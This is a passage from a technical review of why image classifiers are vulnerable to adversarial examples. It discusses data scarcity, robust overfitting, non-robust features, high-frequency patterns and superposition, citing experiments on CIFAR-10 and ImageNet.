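To prove this, they consider what can be inferred about θ from the training examples. With few examples, θ remains so uncertain that the best estimate of it is a vector with small entries. An attacker can subtract this estimate from points of one class and add it to points of the other. Given only the training examples, the two classes are then indistinguishable, so no classifier trained on them can do better than chance. The same change works on every point of a class and against every such classifier, so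 in this model adversarial examples transfer.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data as well as its dimension. In a second model, every value is exactly 1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example can again be enough, even under attack. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, and adding a first layer that works like rounding greatly reduced the number of MNIST images that networks needed for robustness. The added layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

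Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on parts of real datasets. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained wide residual network correctly classified almost every training image under attack but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%.

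### A shortage of data is not a generalisation gap

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that current classifiers lack robustness because they fail to generalise. This fits their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network well, since it was robust on its training images but much less so on new ones. A standard network has no such gap, because attacks fool it even on the images it was trained on.

The Gaussian model nevertheless shows how random noise in the training set could cause adversarial examples even when test error is tiny. In the example with one training point, the classifier has not overfitted by the usual measure, but noise makes up 94% of the squared length of its weight vector, and the attack exploits that noise.

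If standard networks were vulnerable for this reason, their adversarial examples should depend heavily on the training sample. In the worked example, an attack on a classifier built from one training point lowers the score of a classifier built from another by only about 300 out of 3,072. But when Szegedy and colleagues lengthened the adversarial changes they had made for a network trained on one half of MNIST, the changes often fooled a network trained on the other half. More data should also help without adversarial training, as averaging ten points does in the worked example, but Stutz and colleagues saw no such benefit from larger training sets.

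A lack of data can limit how robust a network becomes when it is trained for robustness on photographs. This does not imply that a network trained in the standard way has overfitted the task it was trained on.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training does produce overfitting in the classical sense. In standard training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off, even after the network has fitted every training label. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a different pattern in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. After 100 passes through the training set, they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. Error on attacked test images immediately dropped to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while error on attacked training images kept falling.

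The table gives the lowest error on attacked test images during training and the error at the end.

| Dataset | l-infinity attack, lowest | l-infinity attack, end | l2 attack, lowest | l2 attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

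Reducing the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the error curves, and the lowest error was higher. Wider networks generally had lower minimum and final errors, but the gap between the two stayed large at every width. The overfitting therefore comes from training too long, not simply from having too many parameters.

Stopping adversarial training early prevents most of the harm from overfitting, and it worked as well as more elaborate methods developed over several years. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, had a published error of 43.4% under attack on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% against the same attack with the same architecture by running ordinary adversarial training and keeping the best intermediate network. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

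Choosing the best network by its test error makes the result look better than it should, so they also set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training. This hardly changed the outcome. They then compared early stopping with other remedies, using a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Remedy | Lowest error under attack | Error of the final network |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with 1,000 held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
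| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images labelled by another network | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The usual remedies either had too little effect or restricted the network so much that it fitted the data poorly. Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone, and they still had to be combined with it because the error fluctuated strongly from one pass to the next.

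It is less clear why adversarial training overfits in this way. Memorised wrong labels and atypical images may contribute, and Donhauser and colleagues prove that fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when every label is right. But robust overfitting cannot explain why standard networks are vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy on attacked images by about eight percentage points in a network that adversarial training has already made fairly robust, and even the best network from partway through training misclassifies 43% of those images.

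### How far more data can go

The extra images in the last row of the table came from a collection of 500,000 small photographs without reliable labels. A standard network labelled them, and adversarial training used those labels as if they were correct. Later work used generated images instead, in much larger numbers. The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench from 2024 used six times as many generated images as the best from 2023, but its robust accuracy was less than three percentage points higher. The two entries also differ in other ways.

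Bartoldson and colleagues studied this trend systematically in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), training WideResNets of various sizes on large synthetic datasets. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), they found that robust accuracy grows with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%. Synthetic images that match the statistics of real photographs more closely give more robustness for the same amount of computation, while low-quality images limit how much further scaling helps.

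The 90% ceiling is an extrapolation, since the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was still below 74% in April 2026. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed attacked images to people, who misclassified some of them too. Part of the remaining error is therefore not a failure of the network. If an attack within the budget makes a small, blurry deer look like a horse to a person, the benchmark still counts "horse" as a mistake.

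## Features that predict the label but do not survive small changes

Memorising wrong labels makes a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, but Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that learning the data well can also do so. Images may contain patterns that predict the label as reliably on new photographs as on the training photographs, but that a small change to the image can reverse.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

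For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. One feature might measure how furry an animal looks, and another might respond to a faint texture. They shift and scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

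where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has changed every image in the worst way the budget allows:

E[ the minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the earlier model, each of the 3,072 values averages 0.51 in one class and 0.49 in the other, with a noise standard deviation of 0.25. The sum of the values, suitably scaled, has a usefulness of 0.91. An attacker who moves every value 0.02 toward the other class's average, about five steps on a 0–255 scale, changes the usefulness to −0.91. If the averages were 0.7 and 0.3, the same attack would only lower the usefulness from almost 1 to 0.90.

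Standard training lowers the loss using any feature that predicts the label, and does not favor ears or a tail over a texture people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues work out the consequences for two classes of normally distributed points with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of x · Σ<sup>−1</sup>μ, which gives a coordinate more weight the less it varies. If the first coordinate averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the weights are 1 and 1,000. The classifier then makes almost no errors, but its boundary is only 0.10 from the class averages, so an attack of length 0.2 makes almost every answer wrong.

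For small budgets, they show that adversarial training replaces each variance s in this calculation with

s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4),

where c grows with the budget. With c = 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 0.97, and the boundary moves to 0.73 from the class averages. The classifier now gets 13% of unaltered points wrong, but only 21% under the same attack. The standard boundary resembles the tilted one with the score x<sub>1</sub> + k·x<sub>2</sub>, except that x<sub>2</sub> carried no information about the label. Here the low-variance coordinate is the best clue in the data, and relying on it less costs accuracy.

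### A training set reduced to robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make standard training produce a more robust network. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter. Let g(x) be the values in its last hidden layer. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to minimise

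‖g(x<sub>r</sub>) − g(x)‖.

The finished image x<sub>r</sub> produces nearly the same values as x in the robust network and is given the same label as x. Patterns that the robust network ignores should still come from the random starting image, so they have no relation to the label. The control used the same procedure with a standard network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

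| Training method and images | No attack | l2 changes up to 0.25 | l2 changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images filtered by the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Standard training on the images from the robust network produced a network with a good deal of robustness. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images do not merely encode the weights of the network that filtered them. Still, the new network was much less robust than the one that filtered the images. With changes of up to 0.25, it withstood attacks on 77% of its own training images, 62% of new images filtered the same way, and 48% of ordinary test images. Part of the shortfall is therefore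 a generalisation gap, and part comes from the difference between filtered and ordinary images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that networks trained on such filtered images have only limited robustness to AutoAttack in the l-infinity norm. The original filter was trained against l2 changes, so the different norm may explain some of this weakness. Their result is still a reason to treat the filtered images as more robust than ordinary ones but not free of fragile patterns.

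### Learning from mislabelled adversarial examples

The most direct test of overfitting is whether the perturbations contain anything that helps classify new images. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each training image, perturbed the image until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labeled the result with the target class. A photograph that still plainly shows a cat might therefore be labeled "dog". They then trained a new network, from random weights, on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

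One version used a random target class, while the other always used the next class in the list, so every cat in CIFAR-10 became a "deer", for example. The changes had an l2 length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as birds and insects.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
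| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the networks trained with random and next-class targets scored 55% and 44%, so their success does not depend on quirks of the original test set.

If the attacks had exploited only accidents of the first network or its training sample, the new network would have learned those accidents, which would not have helped it classify new photographs. The relabelling experiment is therefore the strongest evidence against overfitting as a general explanation, because it shows that the perturbations themselves contain information about the target class. The small generalisation gap of standard networks shows only that a vulnerable network need not have overfitted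 in that sense.

Training on the relabelled images also distinguishes useful non-robust features from combinations of a useful, robust part and a useless, fragile one. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the definition admits such combinations. An example is the tilted score x<sub>1</sub> + 10x<sub>2</sub>, where x<sub>1</sub> is the useful part and x<sub>2</sub> the useless one. An attack on this score mainly changes x<sub>2</sub>, so a network trained on the relabelled results would learn to rely on x<sub>2</sub>, which doesn't help classify new images, and to associate x<sub>1</sub> with the wrong class. The networks trained in the experiment could classify new images, so the perturbations in their training data cannot consist only of useless parts.

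### Could the information come from somewhere else?

With random targets, some of the accuracy comes from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Random labels are unrelated to the feature at first, but the attack moves it by 0.1 towards each new label, which creates a weak correlation that a network can learn from. If every cat is instead labelled "dog", the feature is still 0.9 after the attack, which indicates a cat and conflicts with the new label.

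*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images with random targets but only 6.81% with next-class targets. The 23.5% is a lower bound, because a deeper network could extract more from robust features. The 43.7% from the next-class experiment is therefore safer evidence than the 63.3% from the random-target experiment.

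Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the next-class network gave the next class, a sign that it had learned the visible content. It did so for 16.2% of test images and gave the true class for 43.7%. When they used a robust network to make the altered images, the network trained on those images gave the next class for 65.5% of test images and the true class for 5.8%.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection: a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images have not been perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 for only two passes through CIFAR-10, used it to label the 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace also had an MNIST network assign digits to the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST.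 A new network trained on those pictures and digits classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly. He concluded that the wrong labels contain information about what the first network has learned.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this description in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), but think it supports their case. If a network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because green backgrounds often go with frogs, a new network can learn a real regularity from the wrong label. This works only if the first network relies on patterns that generalise.

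Wallace's mechanism also cannot fully account for the next-class experiment. His labels depended on the first network's mistake on each image, whereas a next-class label depends only on the true class. Next-class labels therefore contain no information about the network, so any useful information must be in the perturbations.

### How perturbations can outweigh the visible image

A network can learn from changes too faint to see, even when the image also shows a clear cat, if those changes match the labels more consistently than the visible content does. A linear classifier with two classes and random labels illustrates this. Suppose its weights are the sum of all training images, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, and every attack adds the same vector of length 0.5 for one class and subtracts it for the other. Multiplying by the labels makes the perturbations all point in the same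 direction, so over 50,000 images they add up to a vector of length 25,000. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 after subtracting the average pixel value, but its visible content enters the sum with a random sign, so that content adds up to a length of only about 3,100.

In 2024, Soichiro Kumano and colleagues proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer and training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In their setting, a perturbation contains a weighted combination of the training images, with signs that depend on the labels, so it carries information about the classes even if it looks like noise. A network trained on such perturbations learns largely the same decision boundary as one trained on ordinary images, except in certain regions. The theory explains how networks can learn from perturbations, but its assumptions do not fit photographs, which are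 too similar to one another to be nearly perpendicular.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Learning from perturbations works with ordinary attacks, but an attacker can also find adversarial examples from which it fails. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed them by attacking one ResNet-18 while keeping ten others on the correct answer. His attack minimises

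loss of the attacked network for the target class + average loss of the other ten for the true class.

He compared it with an ordinary gradient attack on CIFAR-10, using perturbation limits of 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 2.5 in the l2 norm. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network into the same class | Accuracy after training on the altered images | Next class given instead |
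|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one, and networks trained on them learned nothing useful about the target class. He calls them bugs, meaning errors of one classifier that reflect nothing in the data. Crawford and colleagues later used the same word for examples that leave other networks' outputs almost unchanged.

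An accuracy of 2.5% is well below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that the altered images do contain useful features. The attack strengthens the true class for the ten other networks, so the images probably contain especially clear signs of that class but are labelled as the next one. They lack useful information about the target. The ordinary l-infinity attack also gave a network that preferred the next class to the true one, unlike the l2 attack of length 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. How much a new network learns from the perturbations therefore depends on the norm and the size of the attack.

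Nakkiran also built a task in which overfitting alone makes a network vulnerable. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise around pixel values of −1 or 1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then altered its prediction on almost every test image. After one pass through the training set, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was still robust.

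Engstrom and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can arise from bugs, including overfitting, and write that they never meant to rule this out. They claim that networks would still be vulnerable if every such bug were removed, because useful non-robust features would remain. The black and white images support part of their argument, since standard training on them produces a robust network when there is no label noise or overfitting. The data therefore affect whether standard training produces a vulnerable network.

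### Why adversarial examples transfer

If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a change that reverses those features should fool both. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate samples, since any large sample of the same kind of image contains the same useful features.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. They predicted that the architectures that learned most from these images should be the ones that tend to pick up the same features as the ResNet-50, so its adversarial examples should also transfer best to them after standard training. The results matched this prediction. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the examples that Nakkiran designed not to transfer are also consistent with it, because networks could not learn the target class from them.

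However, five architectures are a small sample, and general similarity to a ResNet-50 could raise both scores. That similarity could include shared features, but also similar responses to patterns that are not useful.

### Are the features useful for other learning objectives?

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features should count as real features. They point out that a network can learn to associate a meaningless pattern with a class if someone plants it in the training images, so predicting labels is weak evidence that a pattern is meaningful. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns in other ways.

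They tested this with three methods that do not use labels. The first trains a network to give similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), the second trains it to fill in hidden patches, and the third trains it to remove added noise (a diffusion model). They trained each on images filtered by a robust or a standard network, as in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, and then trained a linear classifier on what the network had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

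| Images and learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive learning | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised learning | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion model | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Non-robust features lost much more of their usefulness than robust ones did when the learning method changed. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained with different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular learning method.

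The comparison favours supervised learning, because a supervised network produced the filtered images and may have dropped patterns that only the other methods need. But the robust images were produced the same way and did much better. The results therefore limit the claim that non-robust features belong to the data alone, since a network's training task affects whether it can use them. They do not support overfitting as the explanation, because a shortcut that works on new photographs still generalises, even if it has little to do with what the photographs show.

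### High frequencies and human perception

Some patterns that networks use consist of fine detail. Any image is a sum of smooth, low-frequency patterns and fine, high-frequency ones, and a filter can remove either kind. In 2019, Dong Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images that kept only the high frequencies. The networks correctly classified more than half of new images of this kind, although people could see almost nothing in them. Engstrom and colleagues took a similar demonstration as further evidence that networks use predictive patterns that mean nothing to people.

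In 2020, Haohan Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. For some images, a network gave the correct label to the high-frequency part, which looked like noise, and a wrong one to the low-frequency part, which a person could still recognise. They also found that networks tend to learn low frequencies first and use high frequencies to fit the remaining training images. High-frequency patterns can therefore help a network both classify new images and memorise training images.

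Non-robust features are not the same as high-frequency ones. Giving a network larger filters made the perturbations that fool it smoother, but the network remained almost as vulnerable. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that it helped them withstand high-frequency noise but made them worse with fog and changes in contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies.

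People may also be somewhat sensitive to these patterns. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) measures how recognisable adversarial perturbations are and argues that their recognisable content causes the networks' errors. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of a photograph, altered to make networks see different classes. They asked, for instance, which version looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

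The effect on people is much weaker than the one on networks, since someone can pick the more cat-like of two pictures of something else without mistaking either for a cat. But it suggests that at least some of the patterns in these perturbations are related to what people see, which would be surprising if the patterns were only quirks of artificial networks.

### Superposition: features that share directions

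A rival account locates the fragility in how a network stores its features. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's values, such as a direction for fur. A layer is in superposition if it stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions cannot then all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also changes the readings of others. If a<sub>i</sub> is the activation of feature i and v<sub>i</sub> its direction, with length 1, the reading of feature j is

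a<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> a<sub>i</sub> (v<sub>j</sub> · v<sub>i</sub>).

The sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary images if few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

If a layer with two dimensions represents three features in directions 120° apart, the product v<sub>j</sub> · v<sub>i</sub> of any two different directions is −1/2, and an image with only feature 1 active gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Adding 0.5 of each of the other features halves the reading of feature 1. But a network that picks the class with the largest reading still always picks the strongest feature, because each reading equals 1.5 times that feature's activation minus half of the total activation.

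Now let features 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, with feature 2 perpendicular to both. The readings are

a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>3</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and a<sub>3</sub> − a<sub>1</sub>.

An image with activations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 for features 1, 2 and 3 belongs to class 1, and the network labels it correctly. Adding 0.2 of feature 3 lowers the network's reading of feature 1 to 0.3, and the network picks class 2, although feature 1 is still the strongest and feature 2 has not changed. The shortest change that reaches the boundary alters each activation by 0.033 and is 0.058 long. If the three directions were perpendicular, the shortest change would be 0.071 long, and it would have to make feature 2 actually as strong as feature 1. The vulnerability depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on how many there are.

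Superposition makes a single layer only modestly easier to attack. If n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, an attacker with a fixed l2 limit on changes to the activations can shift any one feature's reading √(n/m) times as far as without superposition, ignoring any thresholds that suppress small readings. The factor is 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions, and a factor of ten would require 100 features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the effect builds up across layers because disturbed features in one layer disturb those in the next.

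### Tests in small networks and image classifiers

Elhage and colleagues first linked superposition to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained very small networks to compress a list of features and reconstruct it. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the network stored per dimension, and the more vulnerable it became to attack. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

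Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and stronger attacks, and again found that vulnerability mostly rose with the number of features per dimension, though it dropped temporarily when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison it roughly halved the average interference. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so robustness does not depend only on the amount of superposition.

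No one can directly count the features in an ordinary image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's values as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. At the same number of active directions, the approximation was more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than for standard ones. They take this as a sign that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition. In the standard network's last stage, the average number of active directions rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under a multi-step attack.

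Both results have other possible explanations. Adversarially trained networks may discard more of the image, which would leave less to reconstruct. An autoencoder trained on clean images may need extra directions to describe any unusual input. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real classifier and observe the effect on robustness, so they cannot say how much it contributes.

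Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper accepted at a machine learning conference in 2026, built a task in which they could compute the true class after any attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most. A linear network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. If W holds the weights of the first layer, and w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>t</sub> are the directions in which the network reads the original and the target class, the best attack of a given l2 length is proportional to

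W<sup>T</sup>(w<sub>t</sub> − w<sub>s</sub>).

The attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, where 1 means the same direction. This is not strong evidence by itself, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference, which a gradient attack on a linear network should follow. The control experiment is more informative. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class.

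The next experiment used vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions was used to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The prediction had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effect when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional layer also reduced clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. The experiment explains which other classes' scores an attack changes, but not how close the decision boundary is.

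An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has ten classes and hundreds of dimensions in its last hidden layer, so its class directions don't have to overlap. Superposition would have to act mainly through features in earlier layers, and the evidence for that is still indirect. Overlap is harder to avoid in ImageNet networks such as ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions.

### Where the two accounts disagree

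If non-robust features explain adversarial examples, the fragility comes from patterns in the images, and any network that uses those patterns will be fragile too. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with when a layer has too many features packed into it. Feature averaging also turns fairly robust features into a fragile rule, but it does so by merging them.

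If a layer gets more dimensions but the images stay the same, the superposition account implies that the network should become more robust, whereas the feature account gives no reason to expect much change. Von Berg and colleagues found larger distances to the decision boundary in wider networks, but width also affects training in other ways.

Ilyas and colleagues kept the network the same but trained it on images filtered by a robust network. Standard training then produced a more robust classifier, as the feature account predicted. This result could also be consistent with superposition if the filtered images contain fewer features to store, but Ilyas and colleagues did not measure how many features their networks stored.

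The relabelling experiment is harder to explain by superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. In the example with three features, however, the best attack towards class 2 also adds feature 3, which is a sign of class 3 in ordinary images. A new network that learned to associate feature 3 with class 2 would be misled on those images. The more a perturbation relies on interference, the less a new network should learn from it about ordinary images. The experiment's accuracy of 43.7% is far above chance but less than half of that from normal training, which is compatible with a mixture of both mechanisms.

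The effect of weight decay could also help distinguish between the accounts. In transformers without a narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimensions of the last hidden layer's values from 29 to 6, while the correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They therefore suggest that regularisation may create vulnerability, but Tanay and Griffin found that stronger weight decay made LeNet harder to fool. Measuring robust accuracy across the same range of weight decay would be a more direct test than the correlation.

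Superposition can also explain transfer without fragile patterns in the data. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the input features were independent, and 98% of the time when correlations between the features forced every network into nearly the same arrangement of directions. Rotating all the directions together makes no difference, because the angles between them determine the best attack. Two networks can therefore make the same error because they arrange the same features in the same way, so transfer alone does not show that a perturbation contains a pattern that predicts the target class.
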